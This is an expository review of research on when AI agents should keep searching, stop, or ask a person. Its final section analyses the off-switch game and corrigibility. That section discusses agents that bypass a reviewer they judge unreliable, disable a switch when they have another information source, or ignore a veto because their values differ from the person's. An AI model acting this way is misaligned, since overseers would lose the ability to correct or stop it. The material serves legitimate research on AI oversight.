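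Chu and Huang's results suggest that the mistakes came from reasoning, because the models already had all the information they needed. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence so far. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. These results are consistent with the box game, where the probabilities were impossible to work out. Chu and Huang's models could calculate the probabilities, and usually chose correctly without being given them.

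Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, measured agents' judgements, beliefs and actions separately. The agents answered questions with a search tool that the researchers could break, so that it returned unrelated paragraphs. The researchers asked whether the latest result was useful in a separate copy of the conversation, so the question did not appear in the agent's later turns. The models called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time but mostly went on searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7 percent of questions.

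Continuing to search was often unnecessary because the models already knew the answer. When Zhang and colleagues forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. Without being forced, it had answered only one of them. The models' stated beliefs don't explain this either. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering immediately at 595 points, but it did so at only 32 of them. The rational behaviour in the contract study evidently doesn't extend to every decision about when to stop.

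Telling the agents about the action limit and the scoring penalties helped only partly. The original instructions didn't mention that the agent had only eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search was not clearly a mistake. With both facts in the instructions, the three smallest models answered more often, but usually with their last action. When the limit doubled to sixteen actions, they waited until the sixteenth and didn't get more answers right. Adding a penalty of 0.05 per search, against 1 for a correct answer, didn't change this. When told of a search penalty, Haiku answered almost every question, whether or not its searches were working. That raised its score, but it still wasn't using the evidence to decide when to stop.

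A limit enforced by the surrounding program worked for every model. After the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the program removed the option to search. With this limit, Haiku's average success across working and broken tools rose from 50.1 to 59.8 percent. The AMV-Guard gate of Wang and colleagues also takes the decision away from the model, but it calculates the value of each check instead of counting failures. A fixed limit of five suits these tasks, but in others it would stop the search too late or too soon.

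Models can also fail to consider how looking will change their options. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests this with stories about time travel. In one, a dance can go ahead only if a golden dragon head was on the troupe's van, and there is a 70 percent chance that somebody left it behind. The agent can travel back once and load the head. But anything the agent has read in a record stays true, so if it first looks at a photo that shows the head still in the hall, it can no longer load the head. Looking at the photo cuts the chance of success from 100 to 30 percent. The agent can't avoid all records, because it needs to read another one to learn the gate where the troupe should gather.

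In 30 stories of this type, DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record in 4 percent of its attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28 percent, GPT-6 Luna in 39 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56 percent. The last three models understood the rule. After reading a harmful record, they almost always gave up the blocked change or attempted it while predicting that it would fail. In one story, Haiku worked out that acting immediately had a 0.6 chance of success and that an unfavourable photo would make success impossible. It looked at the photo anyway, without calculating that looking would lower its chance to 0.3.

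A note under every record, warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, reduced the rate to between 1 and 6 percent for these three models. The note was the same for harmless records, so the models must have worked out for themselves which ones to avoid. They still read the records they needed. A single reminder in the rules removed only a third to a half of the harmful reads. The models had been failing to compare acting now with looking first, but they could do it when prompted at the moment of choice. The side effects of looking are rarely stated as clearly in real tasks as in these stories, so a general reminder may be less effective there.

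### Training models to search less, or better

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) finds that stricter instructions about tool use, explicit reasoning and direct changes to a model's activations all change how readily it calls tools overall. The model makes fewer unnecessary calls but also skips more of the ones it needs.

Reinforcement learning can instead penalize searches. In theory, a fixed penalty per search is enough if it equals the value of the resources a search uses, because a correct answer already earns a reward. *SAAS* (2026) nevertheless rejects a fixed penalty because some questions need far more searching than others. If the model can answer a question without searching, every search reduces its reward. Otherwise, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer in other attempts at the same question. Both penalties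 apply only when the final answer is correct, so the model can't gain by giving a quick wrong answer.

This teaches a model to avoid unnecessary searches, but the penalty depends on how other attempts turned out, not on the resources a search uses. The agent can't know those outcomes when it decides whether to search, so a sensible check can be penalised because the model would have been right without it. The training is useful only if the model learns to recognise in advance which questions it can answer without searching.

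Training can also make an agent search too little. In *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a model learns to assess whether its search has found enough. With the assessments alone, it drifted back towards shallow searching. Penalising it for relying on them too readily, and rewarding assessments that led to better searches, made its searching more thorough and more stable. Ding and colleagues' trained agent did the opposite, testing first even when guessing was the better choice. Rewarding the final result, even with the correct deduction for each observation, evidently doesn't guarantee that a model learns when an observation is worthwhile.

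## When should an agent ask a person?

An agent can treat asking a person as one more check, with its own burden and reliability, and ask if the answer is worth more than the burden. But people differ from databases in ways that affect this decision. The burden depends on what the person is doing when the question arrives, and the reply may leave out the fact the agent needs. If the agent acts without asking, the person may also notice a mistake and correct it, giving the agent information it didn't request.

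### What a question costs

An interruption takes up more of a person's time than answering the question does. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites work by Meyer and colleagues on how long programmers take to recover from an on-screen interruption: 10 to 15 minutes if they are fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes if they are working on architecture or security. A question that takes half a minute to answer can therefore delay a programmer's work by an hour, though the delay may be much shorter if the question can wait for a break.

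Some questions also take more effort than others. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, give each question the cost

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

where r is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how valuable the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. A language model rates both. It should give a high v only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. Asking a customer to confirm their only order might get 18 for readability and 2 for value, for a cost of 1.9. An equally readable question about which replacement they would accept might get 9 for value and cost 1.2.

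Human raters compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they thought one took more effort, their choice matched the formula's 75 percent of the time. The formula's last term measures waste more than effort, so an agent that already weighs a question's value against the effort it requires should leave that term out. Otherwise, it will penalise a low-value question twice.

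The simplest way to protect users is to cap the number of questions. In tests with eight models and simulated customers, a limit of one to three questions per task cut the total cost by 36 to 73 percent and kept 86 to 94 percent of the reward. When the agent also checked each question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the cost fell by another 13 percent, with little loss of reward.

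Zhang and colleagues also tried a gate based on the value of information. It lowered the reward, and the cost was slightly higher than with no restriction (30.7 against 29.5 on a scale of 100). However, the gate compared the price of a question with its estimated information gain, which can be high even if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. The result is therefore weak evidence against a rule that estimates how the answer would affect the outcome.

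### Ask first or act first?

REVOIR, a method that Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, does estimate that effect. The hidden state is the user's intent, meaning what they want from an ambiguous request. When REVOIR answers questions, each turn goes as follows:

1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. Rescaled to add up to 1, the scores serve as the agent's belief.
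2. The model writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under each of the five meanings and updates the belief after each reply.
3. It estimates how good its answer would be after each reply, takes the average, and subtracts what it costs the user to read the question and write the reply. The result is the value of asking.
4. It estimates how good its answer would be now. If the user can correct a wrong answer, it adds what a second attempt would earn after a simulated correction, minus the cost of the correction. The result is the value of acting.
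5. It asks the best question if the value of asking is higher, and otherwise acts.

Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. The agent gives the 1947 film a probability of 0.7. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one nothing, and a question costs the user 0.1. If the conversation ends with the agent's answer, the values are

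answer now: 0.7

ask, then answer: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

so the agent should ask. If the user can correct a wrong answer, also at a cost of 0.1, the value of answering now becomes

0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97

and the agent should answer first. Asking costs the user 0.1 every time, while a correction costs 0.1 only in the 30 percent of cases where the first answer is wrong. The first answer then does the work of a question, because the user's reaction shows which film they meant.

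Acting first is a good idea only if mistakes do little damage and the user notices them. If a wrong action also does damage worth more than 0.23, the agent should ask first. When a customer complains about a misdelivered parcel, for example, the shop has already paid for the delivery. If users corrected only half of the wrong answers, answering first would earn 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.835, which is less than asking first would earn.

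According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve each step, while experienced users let it run and intervene when something goes wrong. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it.

### How well REVOIR works

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a simulation in which an agent prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asks.

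REVOIR's lead over the agent that always asks probably comes from examples of other users' preferences, which helped it guess what a new user might want. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50 to 52 percent of preferences, about the same as the agent that always asks, but it asked only one-eleventh as many questions. So the value calculation seems to explain why REVOIR asked fewer questions better than it explains the lead.

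The second test used ambiguous factual questions like the one about Santa. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and its loosest word limits, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. The total number of questions and corrections fell for REVOIR but rose for every other method that could ask. An agent that kept asking until it was certain enough went from 3.9 questions to 9.9.

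With this small model, REVOIR's answers were hardly better than those of an ordinary agent that decides for itself when to ask. When answers were final, REVOIR scored 0.544 with 3.95 questions, while the ordinary agent scored 0.541 with 3.80 and generated and read less than a sixth as much text. REVOIR's lead in accuracy was clearer with larger models.

Ordinary agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort rose. With GPT-5.4-mini, they asked very few at any setting above "low", and the extra reasoning improved their answers only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models followed a similar pattern. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether they need to know more. Reasoning helped a model greatly in the box game in the previous section because the prompt contained all the probabilities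 it needed. Here the model is missing information that it can't work out by reasoning, such as which film the user has in mind.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often answered every version of an ambiguous question at once instead of asking which one the user meant. When asked about Santa, it named the lead actors in four different productions. These direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. Answering every version works when the user doesn't mind reading more, but not when the agent has to commit to one action, such as shipping a parcel to one of a customer's possible addresses.

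REVOIR also follows the one-step rule, so it may skip a question that is useful only together with a second one.

### A price instead of a threshold

Many agents ask questions until their confidence passes a threshold, but the best threshold varies with the task and the price of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) remove the threshold in *Value of Information*, using the same kind of calculation as REVOIR but without corrections. Their agent asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a positive net value. It asks only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions so that it can consider every possible reply.

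One of their tests is a version of the game 20 Questions in which identifying an animal is worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10. At the same price per question, the agent went on asking about diagnoses for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it. Across all the tasks, it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash in 20 Questions:

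| Price per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At a penalty of 0.20 per question, the method did worse than the best alternative, which was never to ask. If an agent's probabilities are right, asking only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty can't do worse on average than never asking. So unless the loss was due to chance, the model must have overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find its stated probabilities less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. Overestimates do little harm when the penalty is small, which may be why the method did well at low penalties.

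The method has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to set the stakes and the penalty for asking a question. The penalty is also the same for every question, no matter how hard it is to answer or what the user is doing at the time.

### Training a model to ask

REVOIR and the method from Dong and colleagues both calculate the value of a question during the conversation, which takes many calls to a language model. CIGAsk, from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), instead trains a model to ask good questions. It rewards the model for the quality of its final answer, the usefulness of each question, and the decision whether to ask.

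The reward for a question depends on its counterfactual information gain:

ln P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

A frozen copy of the model supplies both probabilities. If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4, or 1.39, which the method multiplies by 0.3 to get a reward of 0.42. Unlike ordinary information gain, this measure counts only information that supports the correct answer. It differs from the value of information because it rewards a question that raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9 even if the model would have answered correctly without asking.

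The training data label each query as ambiguous or clear to teach the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous query or for asking about a clear one, and gains nothing for answering a clear query directly. If p is the probability that a query is ambiguous, this part of the reward averages 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for not asking. On its own, it would lead the model to ask whenever p is above one-third. If the model also gained 0.3 for answering clear queries directly, the threshold would be one-half.

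Li and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on queries about financial tables. One query is about a company's operating loss carryforward, in a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. Before reinforcement learning, the model never asked a clarifying question. Afterwards it asked one for about 87 percent of the ambiguous queries and 26 percent of the clear ones. Only about 16 percent of queries are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of its clarifying questions were about clear queries.

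When trained without the rewards and penalties for when to ask, the model asked about only 17 percent of ambiguous queries. Without the reward for useful questions, it still asked about 76 percent of them, but its answers afterwards were less accurate. When the model being trained supplied the probabilities itself, instead of the frozen copy, it asked about only 23 percent of ambiguous queries, and its overall score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

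A trained model takes less compute to run, but training sets how readily it asks. If the penalty for asking changes, REVOIR can adjust immediately, while CIGAsk would need retraining.

### Do models ask about the facts that matter?

Counting a model's questions doesn't show whether they concern facts that could change its decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model asks about such facts, using Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks in areas such as delivery routes and staff rosters. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and can use a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully described problem. A person or a language model plays an operator who knows the missing facts. In one task, the records say vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 11:40, but the actual deadline is 10:00.

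Because each task is a well-defined optimisation problem, Tang and colleagues can calculate what each hidden fact is worth. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. The loss of any other plan is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to 1. The value of a fact h is then

min over plans x of max{ loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true }

which is the loss of the safest plan the agent could make without knowing h. It uses the worst case instead of an average, so it needs no probabilities. It is zero if the same plan is best either way.

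In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. But asking about it is worth nothing once the other facts are known, because the best blend is the same at both prices. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, so knowing it is worth 0.093. As with the coins under the cups, a fact's value can depend on what else the agent knows. In the vehicle task, knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides is worth nothing on its own, but 0.141 to an agent that knows all the other facts.

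The tasks also contain look-alikes, facts that have the same form as one that matters but don't change the best plan. In the vehicle task, for example, vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which makes no difference. An agent that understands its own plan should ask about vehicle 1 first.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans infeasible | Facts that mattered uncovered | Look-alikes uncovered |
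|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the agents received all the facts at the start, only 5 to 28 percent of their first plans were infeasible. So missing facts caused most of the failures, although the largest tasks were hard for some models even when they had every fact.

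GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the look-alikes. Each model attempted each task once, so chance may explain part of this small difference. The difference disappeared on a group of 17 large tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but uncovered 37 percent of the facts that mattered and 39 percent of the look-alikes.

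The operators answered only questions about specific objects. A real dispatcher would probably also answer "Is there anything unusual today?", so agents may miss fewer facts in ordinary conversations. The restriction on questions affects look-alikes as much as the facts that mattered, so it doesn't explain why the models hardly distinguished between the two. The agents could have used the solver to choose their questions, for example by checking whether the plan would still work if vehicle 1 had to return earlier.

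### Simulated users are too helpful

All the results so far on what agents gain by asking come from simulated users. To see how people behave, Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. When a plan was wrong, people often said only that it was wrong or gave a hint. They left out the fact needed to correct the plan in 43 percent of their replies to wrong plans, compared with 7 percent for a language model playing the operator with ordinary instructions.

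So an agent that plans without asking can expect a simulated user to supply the missing fact as soon as the plan fails. This makes good questions look less necessary than they are. In Ask2Decide, GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, and 98 percent of its first plans were infeasible. After up to two revisions, the share fell to 58 percent, even though the simulated operator was more realistic and often withheld the fact. Tang and colleagues therefore judge an agent's questions by its first plan and report the final plan separately.

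Incomplete replies also weaken the case for acting first. If a user could mean either of two films, the agent can work out which one from "No, that's wrong." With five equally likely meanings, the same reply leaves four. REVOIR's simulated users always wrote a sentence that pointed towards the intended meaning.

People may not notice mistakes either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people whether the answers in recorded conversations would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but they rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Six of the other ten answers conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant, so in those cases the simulated user would have corrected a mistake that a person let pass.

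The effect on an agent's final score is less clear. On 22 tasks with the same agent, 48.5 percent of first plans were infeasible with the ordinary simulated operator, compared with 32.9 percent with people. After revisions, 6.1 percent were infeasible with the simulated operator and 7.6 percent with people, a difference that could easily be chance.

Tang and colleagues used the recorded sessions to build the more realistic operator, which left out the correcting fact in 48 percent of replies. On 24 tasks, this operator led to 20 optimal final plans and the ordinary one to 17, but the realistic operator also led to one more infeasible plan. With either operator, more than half of the first plans were infeasible when the agent had to ask for the facts, and at most two were when it received them at the start. The harm from missing facts therefore doesn't depend on how the operator replies, but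 comparisons between agents may.

### How quickly does an answer lose its value?

An answer helps less if the agent has already done work that depends on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They ran four models on 84 tasks, each missing a piece of information, for more than 6,000 runs in total. After 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the actions the task normally takes, they sent the agent the missing information in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent couldn't ask questions, so the results show the effect of timing and not of its skill at asking.

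They expected the value of the answer to fall as the agent commits itself. If C(t) is the share of its actions up to time t that depend on the missing information, then

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

because the agent can't undo those actions. The goal of a task affects nearly every action, so information about it should lose value quickly. The location of the data affects fewer actions, and the agent may find the data by exploring.

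The table shows how much the answer raised the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded, compared with never receiving it. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains tasks that involve repairing real programs.

| Missing information | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
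| MCP-Atlas: input data | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input data | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraints | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses its value fastest, while information about input data stays useful until about halfway. On MCP-Atlas, the value of knowing the goal fell the most between the first two points, from 0.38 to 0.10, but the value of knowing the input data fell by about the same proportion, from 0.13 to 0.03. On SWE-Bench Pro, information about input data lost its value faster than information about the goal. Each figure is based on 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so the order of the kinds of information is uncertain.

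The results support asking early more clearly than they support any ranking. They don't support the paper's claim that an answer in the second half of a task is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, telling the agent the goal after 90 percent of the work still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. On MCP-Atlas, late answers about the goal made almost no difference. The agent also wastes work when the answer comes late. In a set of simulated office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from 0 to 22 percent as the answer came later.

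In 300 other sessions on the office tasks, the models could decide for themselves whether and when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are about a year old. Information about the goal made no measurable difference at any point in the office tasks, so asking late may have done little harm.

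### Asking while the work goes on

Another advantage of asking early is that the agent can often do other work while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available. In each period, an agent can search for the missing fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can submit its question at any point. Notifying the person, receiving an answer, searching and delay each carry a separate penalty.

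Suppose an agent has four hours of other work, and the person is available in any given hour with probability 0.25, so the average wait for an answer is four hours. If the agent finishes the work before asking, it needs 4 + 4 = 8 hours on average. If it asks at the start and works while it waits, it needs four hours plus any remaining wait, which averages 4 + 0.75⁴ × 4 ≈ 5.3 hours in total. An agent with other work may therefore have more reason to ask immediately than one without, even if both are equally uncertain.

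The agent may also find the answer itself. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the answer is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 0.30. Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there, so a second search succeeds with probability 0.21 and a third with 0.14. At some point it is better to ask. The agent can keep searching after asking and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In that case, the person loses only the attention that the notification took.

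When several agents are waiting, the person can't choose the best question by scoring each agent separately, because whether one agent should come before another can depend on who else is waiting. Suppose the person answers one question an hour. Agent A has two hours of other work left, and each hour until it finishes adds 3 to the total loss. Agent B has no other work, and each hour until it finishes adds 1. The person should answer B first, because A's answer will still arrive in time. The total loss is then 7, compared with 8 in the other order. But if there are two agents like A, answering B first makes one of them finish an hour late, and the total loss is 16, compared with 15 if B comes last.

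Wang and colleagues therefore calculate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, and use these figures to decide who searches, who asks and whose question comes first. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, their method's average cost was within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible and 18 to 31 percent lower than under three common rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed and that every answer is complete and correct. If replies were incomplete, like those Tang and colleagues recorded, an agent might need to ask twice, and every other agent in the queue would wait longer.

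## Will an agent that values information accept human oversight?

An agent that asks a person a question can still do what it likes with the answer, but oversight also lets the person stop the agent. Being switched off would prevent an agent from reaching almost any goal, which might seem to give it a reason to resist oversight. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) argues that an agent should welcome a veto if it wants what the person wants but isn't sure what that is, because the person's decision tells the agent whether its plan is good.

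### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene. This earns U.
- Switch itself off, which earns 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The human either allows it, which earns U, or switches the robot off, which earns 0.

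Both players want the highest utility for the human. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = E[ π(U) U ] − max{ E[U], 0 }

This is the value of information again, with the human's decision as the observation. A rational human who knows U allows the action only if it does no harm, so Δ can't be negative. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

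Suppose a shop's agent wants to merge two customer accounts that look like duplicates, and nobody can undo a merge. With probability 0.9 the accounts belong to the same customer and merging them is worth 10. With probability 0.1 they belong to different people and merging them loses 50. The agent's options are worth

merge now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

do nothing: 0

ask a perfect judge: 0.9 × 10 = 9

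The agent should therefore ask as long as the delay and the use of the judge's time lose no more than 5 in value. The gain comes entirely from the fact that the judge's veto depends on the value of the action. If a random fault switched the agent off half the times it waited, waiting would earn 2 on average, and the agent should merge at once.

### Fallible people and overconfident agents

Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong with probability e, whichever way the truth lies, asking earns

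9(1 − e) − 5e = 9 − 14e

If the human errs 10 percent of the time, the agent's expected payoff from asking is 7.6, which is 3.6 more than from acting alone. The advantage falls to zero at an error rate of about 36 percent, and above that the agent does better by acting alone. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that an agent can ignore what it learns, because the agent here can't ignore a veto.

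It also matters which mistakes the reviewer makes, since a wrong approval loses 50 and a wrong refusal forgoes only 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs less often when more is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and a higher β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the reviewer would block 27 percent of the good merges but allow fewer than 1 percent of the harmful ones. The reviewer would be wrong about 24 percent of the time overall, yet asking would still be worth 2.5. Asking a reviewer who was wrong about 24 percent of the good merges and 24 percent of the harmful ones would be worth only 1.6.

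If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting becomes

Δ = σ² E[ π′(U) ] − |μ| P(correction)

The slope π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and the human's decision responds to the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

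Overconfidence weakens the argument much faster than human error does. An agent that wrongly puts the chance of harm at 0.01 expects 9.4 from merging now and 9.9 from asking a perfect judge, so it values asking at 0.5 instead of the true 5. If it knows that the reviewer errs in 10 percent of cases, it expects to lose 0.54 by asking and so acts alone, even though asking would raise its true expected return from 4 to 7.6. This agent stops expecting any benefit from asking once the reviewer's error rate reaches just under 5 percent.

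Simply making an agent more uncertain isn't a remedy. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent produced the most value for the human when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that level strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the reduction was steeper when the agent had more actions to choose from. Calibration therefore matters for accepting oversight as well as for deciding when to run a search.

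The agent can also be wrong about the reviewer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an argument by Carey that an agent with a mistaken view of people's rationality or values may resist correction even inside a framework that should prevent such resistance. For instance, an agent that believed this reviewer erred in 40 percent of cases would bypass the reviewer even if the true error rate were 10 percent.

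Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U in their game, and that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it can elsewhere and then decide. Suppose the agent can check whether the two accounts' payment records match, and the check is right in 95 percent of cases. If it finds a match, the chance of harm falls to about 0.6 percent. A reviewer who errs in 10 percent of cases would then block far more good merges than bad ones, so the agent has no reason to ask. Skipping the review is the right decision if the check is that reliable, but the agent would also skip it if it wrongly believed the check was that reliable.

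### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

Human error isn't the only reason for a well-meaning agent to act alone. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the state and assume that the human is perfectly rational. In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has for the job. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

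| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing the kind of code. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is 2, so the person agrees. The overall average is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of

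(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4

In one case in four, the assistant then does something the person would have refused with full information. It still serves the person better than an assistant that always asks, but an observer would struggle to distinguish it from an agent that avoids oversight for worse reasons.

If the assistant can say which kind of code it has, the person can approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. But in some games, partial remedies such as giving the human more information, giving the assistant less information, or allowing only short messages make the assistant defer less often.

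Their game leaves out the burden of asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a cost for the question and another for the human's intervention. In its simplest case, the agent sees a warning sign that the human can't see, and with probability b the human's own private information makes the action harmful. If the harm would be ℓ, the agent should ask about an action with a warning sign when

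b × (ℓ − cost of intervening) > cost of asking

With b = 0.1, ℓ = 50 and an intervention cost of 5, a question is worth asking at any cost below 4.5, however often warning signs appear. But the agent should ask only when it sees a warning sign, so that the human can infer the warning from the question. If it asks every time, the human learns nothing from being asked and must either let every action through or stop good actions along with bad ones.

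### When the agent wants something else

In all these games, the agent is trying to help the person. Suppose instead that the shop's agent values every completed merge at 10 and gives no weight to the harm. It gets 10 by merging at once but only 9 on average by asking a perfect judge, because the judge blocks one merge in ten. The judge's answer is worthless to the agent because it reveals something the agent doesn't care about, and the veto only lowers the agent's payoff. Making the agent less certain about whether the accounts match wouldn't give it a reason to ask.

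The same can be true of an agent that cares about the harm, but too little. In the bad case, the merge earns the agent 10 for finishing the job and does damage of 60, for a total of −50. An agent that gives the damage less than a sixth of its true weight would go ahead even if it knew for certain that the accounts belonged to different people.

One response is to reward deference directly instead of relying on the agent's uncertainty to produce it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies a multi-step problem in which the agent chooses between acting and asking, and learns from rewards to ask when the risk is high and act alone when it is low. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of utilities can guarantee that an agent accepts correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. For the off switch to count as working, the agent must actually end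 up shut down if it waits and the human answers "off". *The Veto Variable* reports Christiano's view that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make deference stable.

In theory, these proposals answer the objection, because an agent with the right rewards defers even when it is confident. The difficulty is then training the agent to have those rewards even in situations that nobody has tested.

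### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

The off-switch game also assumes that the agent can assign a probability to harm. An agent in an unfamiliar environment often can't, and it can't learn by trial and error if a single mistake is irreparable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor instead. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of all the payoffs.

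The chances of surviving each step multiply, so this goal is much more demanding than that of ordinary learning, where the average loss per step only has to shrink. An agent with a 0.1 percent risk at every step has a low average loss, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Plaut and colleagues require both the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor to approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

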